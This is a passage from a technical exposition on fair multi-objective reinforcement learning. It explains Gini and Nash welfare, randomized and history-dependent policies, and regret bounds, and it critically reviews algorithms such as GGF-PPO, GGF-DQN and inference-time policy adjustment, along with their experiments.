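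The drawback of a neo-additive capacity is that it can give the worst hypothesis a large weight even when the credence in it is very small. If the agent's credence in C is one in a million, squaring gives X's zero a weight of about two in a million, and CVaR with t = 0.4 gives it 2.5 in a million. A neo-additive capacity with γ = 0.5 gives it slightly more than a half, but would give it no weight if the credence were exactly zero. Harsanyi's objection to maximin, that an absurdly unlikely crash should not keep someone from flying to Chicago, therefore applies to the neo-additive rule too. The objection has much less force against a distortion function with a moderate slope near 1, because the slope limits the ratio of an unlikely hypothesis's weight to its credence.

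## What changes when a policy must maximize a rank-weighted welfare

So far, each option has had a fixed list of scores. When the options are policies, each score is an expected return, which depends on chance and on a long series of choices. The agent can choose at random, remember which objectives have scored badly so far, and change its plan halfway through. These possibilities matter much more when the agent uses rank weights than when it maximizes a simple total.

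The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities of moving from one state to another that depend only on the current state and action. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, every reward is a list with one entry per objective, such as (1, 0) for an action that earns 1 for A and nothing for B. Each policy therefore has a list of expected returns. In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues posed the problem of finding the policy whose list has the highest generalized Gini welfare, with positive, strictly decreasing weights.

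Siddique and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that it uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same state. Policies that also use the history of what has happened so far can do no better. For discounted rewards, this is because expected returns depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. If a policy that uses the history goes left on a quarter of its discounted visits to a junction, a stationary policy can go left with probability 1/4 on every visit. Doing the same in every state reproduces all the discounted frequencies, and so all the expected returns.

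An agent with a single objective never needs to randomize, but with rank weights, the best stationary policy may have to choose actions at random.

### What a coin toss is worth

Suppose an agent acts once, and welfare is weighted 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the better-off. Going left gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and going right gives the reverse. Either action alone has a welfare of 1/3. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose, each person has an expected return of 1/2, so the welfare is 1/2. The coin toss does better because Gini welfare is concave.

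The coin's advantage disappears if the agent calculates welfare within each *episode*, or run from start to finish. Every episode then ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a welfare of 1/3 either way. The table adds a safe action that gives both people 0.4:

| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Right | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
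| Fair coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Safe action | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*Welfare of expected returns*, called "scalarized expected return" in the research literature, averages each person's return over episodes and then applies the weights. *Expected welfare*, or "expected scalarized return", applies the weights to each episode's returns and then averages the results. Here, the coin maximizes the first and the safe action maximizes the second.

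*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that for any concave welfare function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns. Randomizing never helps an agent that maximizes expected welfare, because a coin toss between two policies has the average of their expected welfares.

### Which average to take first

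Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* about a fleet of agents that delivers limited supplies to several types of household. They want each type to receive the same proportion of the supplies on every run.

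One of their examples, with numbers filled in, compares two policies. The steady policy always gives each person 10. The risky policy gives (0, 20) or (20, 1), each with probability 1/2, so its expected returns are (10, 10.5). With the weights above, the risky policy has the higher welfare of expected returns (10.17 to 10), but the steady policy has the higher expected welfare (10 to 7). Chouaki and colleagues consider the steady policy fairer because it is fair in each run as well as on average.

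This conclusion has a drawback, which they partly concede. The risky policy's expected returns Pareto-dominate the steady policy's, so choosing the steady policy violates Pareto-optimality for expected returns. They propose replacing that requirement with stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions of returns. But if the returns are utilities and both people care about their expected utility, A is indifferent between the policies and B prefers the risky one, so choosing the steady policy for fairness overrules B even though A has no objection to the risky one.

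Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite side. They adjust a trained policy's action probabilities while it is in use, without retraining it, and say that the policy's goal must be the welfare of expected returns. They argue that because the welfare function is nonlinear, expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness". This argument is weak because nonlinearity explains why the two quantities differ, but not which of them measures fairness.

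The paper's method doesn't quite follow the paper's advice either. At each step, it rewards the agent for the increase in the welfare of the returns accumulated so far. Over an episode, these increases add up to the welfare of the final returns minus the welfare of all-zero returns, so the average total over episodes is expected welfare, up to a constant. The paper treats this as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but in the coin example expected welfare is 1/3 and the welfare of expected returns is 1/2.

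In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) suggest that maximizing the welfare of expected returns makes sense for repeated decisions but does not optimize welfare in any particular episode. In their example, a robot taxi starts in neighborhood A and has time for three moves. Each move is either a ride within a neighborhood or an empty trip to the other one. The taxi can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each.

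With a weight of 3/4 on the neighborhood with fewer rides and 1/4 on the other, a day with one ride in each has a welfare of 1, compared with 0.75 for three rides in A and 0.5 for two in B. So the balanced day has the highest expected welfare. But if the taxi spends 40 percent of its days entirely in A and the rest entirely in B, each neighborhood averages 1.2 rides a day, and the welfare of expected returns is 1.2, even though only one neighborhood gets rides on any given day.

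If the same residents call the taxi all year, the alternating plan seems better, since each neighborhood gets more rides. If the taxi runs only once, the residents of B gain nothing from rides they would have had if the lottery had gone the other way. So the choice depends largely on whether the same people use the taxi often enough for good and bad luck to even out.

Expected welfare doesn't fully capture fairness in the one-off case, though. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. Tossing a coin for it has the same expected welfare as giving it to the agent's favorite, but most people would say the coin toss is fairer.

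### Why the best policy depends on where it starts

*Dynamic programming*, the usual way to find an optimal policy, finds the best actions in the last states first and then works backward, using the results for later states to find the best actions in earlier ones. It relies on the Bellman principle that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from any state the agent reaches. Rank weights can violate this principle even when nothing is random.

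Suppose the agent's first step gives the rewards (4, 0), whatever it does. It then chooses between (0, 3) and (3, 1), with no discounting and weights of 2/3 and 1/3:

| Choice | Total from the start | Welfare from the start | Welfare from the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1) | (7, 1) | 3.00 | 1.67 |

(0, 3) is better when judged from the start, because B got nothing from the first step, but (3, 1) is better when judged from the second state, counting only the rewards still to come. In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues give a similar example where the best policy for one starting state is not the best for another. They note that decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, since the agent has an incentive to abandon its plan partway through. Evidence about which value hypothesis is true can also change an agent's plans, but for a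 different reason.

The reversal in the table comes from forgetting. A's 4 and B's 0 are still part of what they have received, so an agent that remembers them will still choose (0, 3). For expected welfare, Peng and colleagues build this memory into the Bellman equation. With r for the list of returns accumulated so far and t for the number of steps left, the best achievable value from state s is

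V(s, r, t) is the maximum over actions a of the average of V(s′, r + reward of a, t − 1) over the possible next states s′.

When no steps are left, V is the welfare of r. With discounting, the agent discounts each reward before adding it to r. In the example, the second state has the value 3.33 with r = (4, 0) and 1.67 with r = (0, 0). Dynamic programming works again, but the agent has to solve the problem for every list of returns it might have accumulated.

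The order of averaging determines whether the agent needs this memory to reach the best result. In an example from the 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues, the agent has one last unit to give to A or B. It is better to give it to B if they already have (10, 2) and to A if they have (2, 10). The paper concludes that the best policy generally depends on the history of rewards. This holds for expected welfare, but not in general for the welfare of expected returns.

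Suppose the two histories are equally likely. Giving the unit to whoever is behind leads to (10, 3) or (3, 10), with an expected welfare of 5.33. Tossing a coin for it, regardless of the history, has an expected welfare of 5.17. But each person's expected return is 6.5 under both policies, so the welfare of expected returns is the same, which fits the earlier result that a stationary policy is enough.

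An agent that maximizes the welfare of expected returns can still be inconsistent even if it remembers past rewards. Suppose it has tossed the coin from the first table and the result is to go left, but the safe action is still available. Going left gives (1, 0), with a welfare of 0.33, while the safe action gives (0.4, 0.4), with a welfare of 0.4, so the agent now prefers the safe action. To stick to its plan, it has to keep giving weight to the chance B had of winning before the toss, even though B has now lost.

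The two goals also differ in how hard they are to maximize. Fan and colleagues study *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the returns. They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof turns the division of indivisible items among people into a decision process in which each state is an item and each action gives it to someone. Finding the division with the highest Nash welfare was already known to be this hard. The same division problem is easy when the goal is the Nash welfare of expected returns, because giving someone an item with probability 1/2 counts the same as giving her half of it.

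An agent that knows the transition probabilities can also maximize the Gini welfare of expected returns efficiently. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, choose the frequencies of all state-action pairs at once instead of working backward. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, and Gini welfare is the lowest weighted sum over all assignments of the weights to people, so the problem becomes a linear program with one constraint for each assignment. Ten people have 3,628,800 assignments, but checking a proposed solution requires only the one that gives the heaviest weight to the lowest return, the next heaviest to the next lowest, and so on.

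### Discounted and average rewards

For an agent that runs indefinitely, maximizing the average reward per step often makes more sense than maximizing a discounted total, and it can also remove the dependence on the starting state. Siddique and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good, some optimal policy has the same average rewards from every starting state. If one region of the environment allowed a fairer result, the agent could travel there from anywhere, and neither the journey nor an unavoidable first reward of (4, 0) would change the long-run average.

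Most algorithms use discounted rewards, however, so Siddique and colleagues calculate how much welfare this can cost. Let γ be the discount factor, R a measure of the largest rewards, and σ a number that tends to be higher for policies that take longer to settle into their long-run behavior. Write σ₁ for the policy that is best for average rewards and σ₂ for the one that is best for discounted rewards. The discounted policy's long-run average rewards then fall short of the best possible welfare by at most

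R(1 − γ)[ρ(σ₁) + ρ(σ₂)], where ρ(σ) = σ / (γ − (1 − γ)σ).

The bound requires γ to be above σ/(σ + 1) for both policies. For example, if R is 1 and σ is 5 for both, γ must be above 5/6. The loss is then at most 0.106 when γ is 0.99 and at most 0.010 when γ is 0.999.

The result is also new for a single objective, where the earlier bound applied only if the eigenvalues of a certain matrix were all different. But a designer can rarely calculate the new bound in advance, because it depends on two optimal policies that are not yet known. The proof also defines σ as the spectral radius of a matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) but mistakenly treats it as equal to the matrix's norm, which can be larger. Using the norm for σ throughout repairs the argument.

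### Nash welfare as a rival

Mandal and Gan ask which welfare function a fair agent should maximize in the first place. They apply each function to expected returns, define Nash welfare as the product of the returns, which ranks policies in the same way as the geometric mean, and propose four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Minimum | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | A policy that is better for someone and worse for no one has higher welfare. | No | Yes | Yes |
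| Anonymity | Swapping people's reward functions changes nothing. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A policy whose welfare lies between that of two others is exactly as good as some mixture of them. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality | The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each person's returns under them. | No | No | Yes |

They prove that Nash welfare is the only function that satisfies all four, apart from functions that always rank policies the same way as it does. Their theorem assumes at least four actions in every state. The case of two people with positive returns shows why the ratio axiom leads to a product. Suppose (4, 1) were better than (2, 2). A's return is twice as high under (4, 1) as under (2, 2), and B's is half as high. The same ratios hold between (2, 2) and (1, 4), so (2, 2) would have to be better than (1,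 4). But anonymity makes (1, 4) exactly as good as (4, 1), which is a contradiction. Assuming that (4, 1) is worse also leads to a contradiction, so (4, 1) and (2, 2) must tie. In the same way, any two lists with the same product tie, and Pareto optimality ranks higher products first.

Gini welfare violates the ratio axiom because changing one person's units can reverse its ranking. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, it ranks (3, 1) above (1, 2), by 1.67 to 1.33. Multiplying B's returns, the second entries, by ten gives (3, 10) and (1, 20), and Gini welfare now ranks the second list higher, by 7.33 to 5.33. Nash welfare ranks the first list higher in both cases, by 3 to 2 and then by 30 to 20.

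Whether this reversal counts against Gini welfare depends on what the factor of ten means. If B's reward function just uses a different unit, the reversal is a serious defect, and Nash welfare has an advantage when nobody knows how to match the units. If B is really ten times better off, A is now the worse-off person under both policies, and a fair rule should be allowed to take that into account. The ratio axiom rules this out, so it is hard to accept for someone who thinks we can compare people's levels of well-being, which is the assumption behind rank weights.

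Nash welfare can still protect badly off people better than Gini welfare does. It is the same for (2, 100) and (1, 200), because doubling one person's return counts as much as doubling the other's. Gini welfare with the same weights is much higher for (1, 200), at 67.3 compared with 34.7.

On the other hand, Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to A's returns in the original example gives (13, 1) and (11, 2), and Nash welfare is now higher for the second list, by 22 to 13. It is also the same for (1, 0) and (2, 0), so it satisfies Pareto optimality only when everyone's return is positive. With negative returns, it can rank worse outcomes higher. If a traffic controller scores two lanes by minus their waiting times, the product is 100 when both waits are ten minutes and 1 when both are one minute, so the longer waits rank higher. Mandal and Gan avoid negative returns by assuming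 that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a designer would have to justify the choice of zero.

Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n people, the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under maximin, provided maximin can give everyone something. No higher fraction is possible in general. Suppose four people can each get 0.01, or three can get 1 while the fourth gets 0.00000001. The Nash policy chooses the unequal action about three-quarters of the time, which leaves the fourth person with about a quarter of her maximin return. The policy that maximizes Gini welfare would choose the unequal action every time unless the lowest position had a weight of at least 0.99. Gini weights therefore provide no comparable guarantee, even when they seem to favor the worst-off heavily.

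Finally, Mandal and Gan compare how quickly an agent can learn each kind of policy when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. They measure *regret*, the total welfare the agent loses over T episodes compared with always following the best policy. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and n people, their bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and, in the upper bounds, logarithms:

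| Welfare function | Regret is at most about | In the worst case, regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

All of these bounds grow with the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the bound and halves the bound on average loss per episode. The Nash bound is far larger than the Gini bound, and much of the gap comes from defining Nash welfare as a product, which makes its bound grow exponentially with the number of people. With five people and ten steps, the product can be as high as 100,000, while Gini welfare cannot exceed 10. If we divide each upper bound by the highest possible welfare, the bounds become nHS√(AT) for Nash and HS√(AT) for Gini, which differ only by a factor of n.

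For the minimum, Mandal and Gan also consider a weaker kind of regret, based on the lowest total any person receives over all T episodes. An agent can then make up for neglecting someone in one episode by favoring her in another. This lowers the upper bound to about HS√(AT), as long as there are not too many people.

Gini welfare is computationally harder to optimize during learning. Before each episode, Mandal and Gan's algorithm searches for the most favorable transition probabilities consistent with its experience so far, together with the best policy for them. They show how to do this efficiently for the minimum and for Nash welfare. For Gini welfare, their method's running time grows faster than exponentially with the number of people, so it is practical only for small groups.

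## Algorithms and experiments in fair multi-objective reinforcement learning

When an environment has too many states to list, researchers train neural networks to approximately maximize Gini welfare. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms for this purpose, and their later papers build on these versions.

### Updating a policy by rank

A *policy-gradient* method changes a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. It uses each action's *advantage*, which is how much higher the expected return is after that action than under the policy's usual mix of actions. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the returns used to calculate advantages.

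With several users, the critic estimates a separate return for each, so every action has one advantage per user. Before an update, the agent ranks the users by their estimated returns from the start of an episode and gives each user the weight for their rank. It then adds up the weighted advantages and continues as if there were only one objective. This works because Gini welfare is a weighted sum as long as the order of the users stays the same.

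For example, suppose that an agent goes left or right at a junction with probability 1/2 each:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return from the start | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Rank weight | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 |
| Advantage of going left | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage of going right | −3 | 0 | +1 |

The combined advantage is (3 + 0 − 5)/9 = −2/9 for left and +2/9 for right. If the probability of left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ starts at 0, the gradient is 1/4 × (−2/9 − 2/9) = −1/9. With a step size of 1, θ falls to −1/9 and the probability of left falls to 0.472. An agent that maximized the mean would raise that probability to 0.583, because going left adds more to A's return than it takes from C's.

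The weights depend on returns over the whole episode, so C's advantages get a weight of 5/9 in every state, including states where C is doing well. If the critic's estimates put the wrong user as worst off, every update favors that user until the estimates are corrected.

Siddique and colleagues applied this to two policy-gradient methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and called the results GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO, after the generalized Gini function. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy.

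### What happens at ties

Two users' weights swap abruptly when their returns cross. In the earlier coin-toss example, going left gives A a reward of 1 and going right gives B a reward of 1. Let p be the probability of going left, and let the weights be 2/3 for the worse-off user and 1/3 for the other. Welfare is then (1 + p)/3 when p is below 1/2 and (2 − p)/3 when it is above. The best policy is p = 1/2, and the slope is 1/3 everywhere below it and −1/3 everywhere above it.

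Updates shrink near the peak of a smooth function because the function flattens there, but they don't shrink here. An agent that changes p by 0.04 at each update could alternate between 0.48 and 0.52 forever. At an exact tie, both ways of assigning the weights give the same welfare but would move p in opposite directions. The agent can use either, provided that it takes smaller steps as training goes on.

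Rank weights tend to pull returns together, so good policies are often at or near a tie. Random errors in the estimated returns slightly smooth the jump in weights at a tie. When A and B are nearly level, some updates rank A last and others rank B last, so each gets an average weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

### Learning values instead

The third algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns to predict the return after each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Its training target is the reward just received plus the discounted return that it predicts for the best next action. GGF-DQN predicts a list of returns for each action, with one entry per user. It treats as best the next action a′ that maximizes the welfare of

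r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the list of rewards just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and Q is the list of predicted returns. The network has to predict the whole list because welfare, unlike a return, isn't the sum of a value now and a value later.

GGF-DQN picks the best action separately for each possible next state, so it maximizes an average of welfares instead of the welfare of the average returns. Siddique and colleagues note that this average is a lower bound on the welfare they want to maximize. The algorithm also acts deterministically, so it would never toss the coin. The policy-gradient methods avoid both problems.

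### The 2020 experiments

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulations. In the first, a manager protects sea otters and the abalones they eat, and the objectives are the densities of the two species. The manager can take five actions, such as introducing otters or enforcing a ban on poaching, and an episode lasts 3,650 steps, or ten years. The second simulation models a traffic junction and has four objectives, one for the waiting time in each direction. In the third, a controller divides bandwidth among 16 computers in a data center.

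The main baselines were ordinary DQN, A2C and PPO, which maximize the total. However, DQN can't handle the continuous bandwidth choices in the data center. The researchers also ran random policies and fixed ones, such as a traffic light that changes on a timer. They averaged the results over 50 runs for the first two simulations and 20 for the third.

In all three simulations, the adapted algorithms had higher Gini welfare than the ordinary ones and a lower *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the users' returns divided by their mean. They also raised the density of the worse-off species. The ordinary algorithms had higher average returns. Siddique and colleagues call the loss at the traffic junction limited, but they show it only in graphs and don't give a number. The higher welfare scores mostly confirm that the training worked, since the adapted algorithms maximize welfare.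 The fall in inequality is more informative because the agents weren't trained on the coefficient of variation.

GGF-DQN did well on the two-species task but poorly on the junction task, where GGF-PPO had the highest welfare. Raising GGF-PPO's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference on the junction task, so the loss from using discounted rewards was probably small.

Each rank weight in these experiments is half the one before. For two species, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, a moderate difference. For the 16 computers in the data center, the worst-off computer has 32,768 times the weight of the best-off one, and the worse-off eight together have 256 times the weight of the other eight. With ordinary Gini weights, the worst-off computer would have only 31 times the weight of the best-off one. The researchers also tried a steeper sequence with the two species, dividing by ten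 at each step, and reached similar conclusions. They used only the halving weights in the data center, where the choice of weights matters much more.

### Users with different entitlements

Some users may have a claim to better service, for instance because they pay for it. In *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) give each user an importance weight as well as a rank weight. They combine the two sets of weights as Torra's weighted ordered weighted average does, using a piecewise linear function.

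The rule is easiest to understand by imagining copies of the more important users. In the paper's example, the rank weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the importance weights are 4/6 for the first user and 1/6 for each of the others, so the first user counts as four people in a group of six. Splitting each rank weight between two positions gives the six positions weights of 3/12, 3/12, 2/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

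If the three users' returns are 10, 5 and 15, the sorted list is 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, and its welfare is (3×5 + 8×10 + 1×15)/12 = 9.17. Changing the second and third users' returns to 12 and 8 makes these two equally important users more equal, and welfare rises to 9.67. (The paper misprints two points on its curve, as 1/6 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 and 5/6, but its results are right.)

The rule no longer favors every transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one. Suppose the privileged user has a return of 15 and the other two have returns of 5 and 10. Moving one unit from the privileged user to the user with 5 lowers welfare from 11.25 to 11, because four copies lose a unit and only one gains. The Pigou–Dalton principle holds only between users with equal entitlements, so a designer who chooses importance weights of 4:1:1 gives up a good deal of fairness.

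In the data-center simulation, one computer had an importance weight of 1/4 and the other 15 had 1/20 each. Those 15 still received more equal bandwidth than under ordinary training. At the traffic junction, raising the weight on cars from the north also shortened the wait for cars from the south, because the same lights serve both.

The species experiment uses importance weights for a different purpose. Yu and colleagues gave sea otters a weight of 0.9 and abalones 0.1, which made the two densities more equal. But abalones naturally live at much higher densities, so the weights may only correct for this difference in scale. If so, it would be clearer to put the scores on a common scale first and use importance weights only for entitlements.

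### Adding memory to value learning

Yu and colleagues also tried to fix a problem with GGF-DQN, which ignores past rewards when it chooses an action. In the earlier example, the first step gives (4, 0) and the agent then chooses between (0, 3) and (3, 1). While training on the first step, the algorithm adds (4, 0) to both options and assumes that the agent will choose (0, 3). In the second state, however, the agent compares only the predicted future returns and chooses (3, 1), so the value learned for the first step is based on a choice that the agent doesn't make.

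They fix this by adding the rewards accumulated so far to the state. Another version can also randomize, solving a small linear program to find the action probabilities whose average predicted returns have the highest welfare. In the coin-toss example, it would choose probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2.

With the two species, each addition nearly always raised the average density and the density of the worse-off species, and reduced inequality. These versions also learned from 60,000 interactions, compared with 600,000 for the policy-gradient methods.

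The improvement probably did not come from making up for past unfairness. The versions with memory beat ordinary DQN even on average density, which is what DQN maximizes. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent can't observe the populations fully, so past rewards may simply help it infer its state. Their formula also applies the welfare function only to predicted future returns. With (4, 0) in memory, it still ranks (3, 1) above (0, 3). To choose correctly, the agent would have to add the accumulated rewards to the predictions before calculating welfare.

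All these methods need a numerical reward for each user. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the rewards with people's judgments about which of two runs is better. Siddique and colleagues mention a 2023 method, FPbRL, that learns fair policies from such judgments. They are easier to collect than numerical rewards, but if each user compares runs only for herself, they don't show whether she is better or worse off than someone else. Rank weights would still need that information from another source.

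### One network for many weights

A designer may not know the right weights before training, or may want to offer several choices. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues train a single network that takes both the state and the weights as input. They draw weights at random during training and reuse each stored experience with different weights. Afterward, a user can enter new weights and get a policy without retraining.

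The algorithms build on Envelope, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues that does this for weights on named objectives. The first version, F-MDQ, replaces the weighted sum with Gini welfare. FN-MDQ adds accumulated rewards to the state, and FNS-MDQ also chooses actions at random.

The paper claims that a policy with the highest Gini welfare always exists in the *convex coverage set*, which contains the policies that are best for some weights on the named objectives. This is true if policies can be mixed, but it can fail for deterministic policies, which F-MDQ and FN-MDQ both use. In the coin-toss example, the safe action, which gives (0.4, 0.4), has higher welfare than left or right. But for any weights on A and B that add up to 1, the better of left and right scores at least 0.5 and the safe action scores 0.4, so no weights select the safe action.

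The formulas for the other two versions have problems too. In the paper's example of why memory matters, the accumulated rewards are (10, 0) and the choice is between (0, 10) and (5, 5). Choosing (0, 10) is fairer overall. FN-MDQ's formula, like Yu and colleagues', applies welfare only to future rewards, so an agent using it would choose (5, 5). FNS-MDQ's formula takes the probability-weighted average of each action's welfare instead of the welfare of the mixture, so it gives a fair coin toss a value of 1/3, no more than going left. The code may differ from these formulas, but as printed they don't match the paper's theory.

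The tests used the two species, a grid where an agent gathers gold, gems and stones, and an online store that chooses advertisements for seven products. Besides Envelope, the baselines were GPI-LS and PCN, two other methods that learn sets of policies. The researchers ran each method five times and measured *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of returns that at least one learned policy dominates, starting from a worst-case point:

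| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Gathering (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

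Hypervolume measures the range and quality of the available trade-offs, not fairness. The paper plots total reward without tabulating it, so the hypervolume figures are the best ones for judging how much performance is lost by optimizing for fairness. Envelope and F-MDQ are the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in the welfare function. F-MDQ's hypervolume is 1 to 6 percent lower than Envelope's, well within the variation between runs. The large gains in the first two simulations appear only after the researchers add memory and randomness, which might help Envelope as well. In the advertising simulation, the differences are too small to mean anything.

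The new methods had the highest welfare scores in all three simulations, and usually the lowest inequality. The exception was the gathering simulation, where PCN and GPI-LS had low inequality because they collected little of anything. FNS-MDQ collected more in total there than the other new methods, which gave it higher welfare but also more inequality. A designer who looked only at the coefficient of variation could easily pick the wrong method.

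One test shows some confusion about what the weights mean. After training on the species problem, the researchers tried weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). If these are weights on otters and abalones, they express three different preferences. If they are rank weights in descending order, as the paper's definition requires, the first and third are the same. The FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ policies were more balanced than Envelope's in all three cases, but it isn't clear whether a user would be choosing weights for species or for ranks.

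Siddique and colleagues also describe Lorenz Conditioned Networks, a 2024 alternative by Michailidis and colleagues. This method uses Lorenz dominance to decide which policies to learn, so it doesn't need a welfare function. But the network takes a target list of returns as input, which may be hard for a user to specify.

### Adjusting a policy after training

The method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* adjusts a deployed agent's action probabilities to make its results fairer without retraining, which can be expensive. Siddique and colleagues took the idea from methods that steer language models while they generate text. A language model's earlier words remain in its context, but an ordinary reinforcement learning policy receives only the current state, so the researchers add a running total of each user's rewards.

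A second network, QFair, learns from recordings of the original policy, with some random actions mixed in. It predicts how much welfare each action will add, given the rewards so far. In the (4, 0) example, (0, 3) would add 2.00 and (3, 1) would add 1.67, so QFair would rank them correctly, unlike the earlier formulas. The agent then multiplies each action's original probability by e^(λq), where q is QFair's prediction for that action and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

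Suppose the original policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and going right is better for welfare. The researchers rescale the scores in each state to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so with two actions they are always −1 and +1. With λ = 1, the probability of going right rises to 0.45, and with λ = 2 it rises to 0.86. The drawback of rescaling is that a trivial difference in welfare shifts the probabilities as much as a huge one.

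The researchers tested the method on the two species and on two grid worlds. One has four rooms with three types of resource, and the other has four crops that regrow at different rates. They compared ordinary agents, adjusted ones and agents that they trained for Gini welfare from the start. In the table, worst-off means the return from the resource or crop that the agent collected least, and inequality is the coefficient of variation. The crop figures suggest a scale on which 1 means that everything came from one source:

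| Agent | Rooms: total | Worst-off | Inequality | Crops: total | Worst-off | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 700 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted PPO | 296 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 804 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GGF-PPO | 280 | 57.05 | 0.29 | 483 | 52.12 | 0.28 |
| A2C | 281 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 600 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted A2C | 269 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 695 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| GGF-A2C | 257 | 2.79 | 0.51 | 614 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
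| DQN | 286 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 530 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted DQN | 287 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 639 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| GGF-DQN | 286 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 619 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The adjustment reduced inequality in every case and usually raised the total, but it barely improved the worst-off objective. In the crop simulation, about 90 percent of each adjusted agent's harvest still came from a single crop. The paper calls these results both fair and efficient, but the claim of fairness is hard to accept when one of the four crops contributes almost nothing.

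GGF-PPO is the only agent that substantially helped the worst-off in both grid worlds. Its total was 3 percent lower than ordinary PPO's in the four rooms and 31 percent lower with the crops. With rank weights that halve at each step, average welfare in the four rooms comes to 45.3 for PPO, 55.0 for adjusted PPO and 75.5 for GGF-PPO. The adjustment therefore achieved about a third of the improvement that retraining did.

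The paper proves that any policy's welfare is at least its total times the smallest rank weight. This guarantee is weak because the bound equals the welfare when one user gets everything. With halving weights, the bound for PPO in the crop simulation is 700/15, or about 47, and PPO's welfare is almost exactly that.

The adjustment may do so little for the worst-off because of how QFair is trained. QFair predicts what will happen if the agent takes one action and then returns to nearly its old behavior. A step toward a neglected crop has little predicted value if the agent would turn back under the old policy before reaching it. Repeating the process with a new QFair trained on the adjusted policy might help, but it would lose some of the convenience of not retraining.

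The higher totals are weak evidence that fairness doesn't reduce the total harvest. If PPO had maximized that total, no adjustment could have raised it from 700 to 804. The ordinary agents must have been well short of the best total, and part of the gain probably comes from correcting their mistakes. GGF-PPO's total is 40 percent below 804, so the 31 percent figure understates how much fairness reduces the harvest. Two of the three agents trained for Gini welfare also failed to share the harvest, and the crop results come from only five runs, so it would be premature to rank the methods.

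The adjusted agents did best in the two-species case. Over 20 runs, they had the lowest inequality of all the methods and the highest density for the worse-off species.

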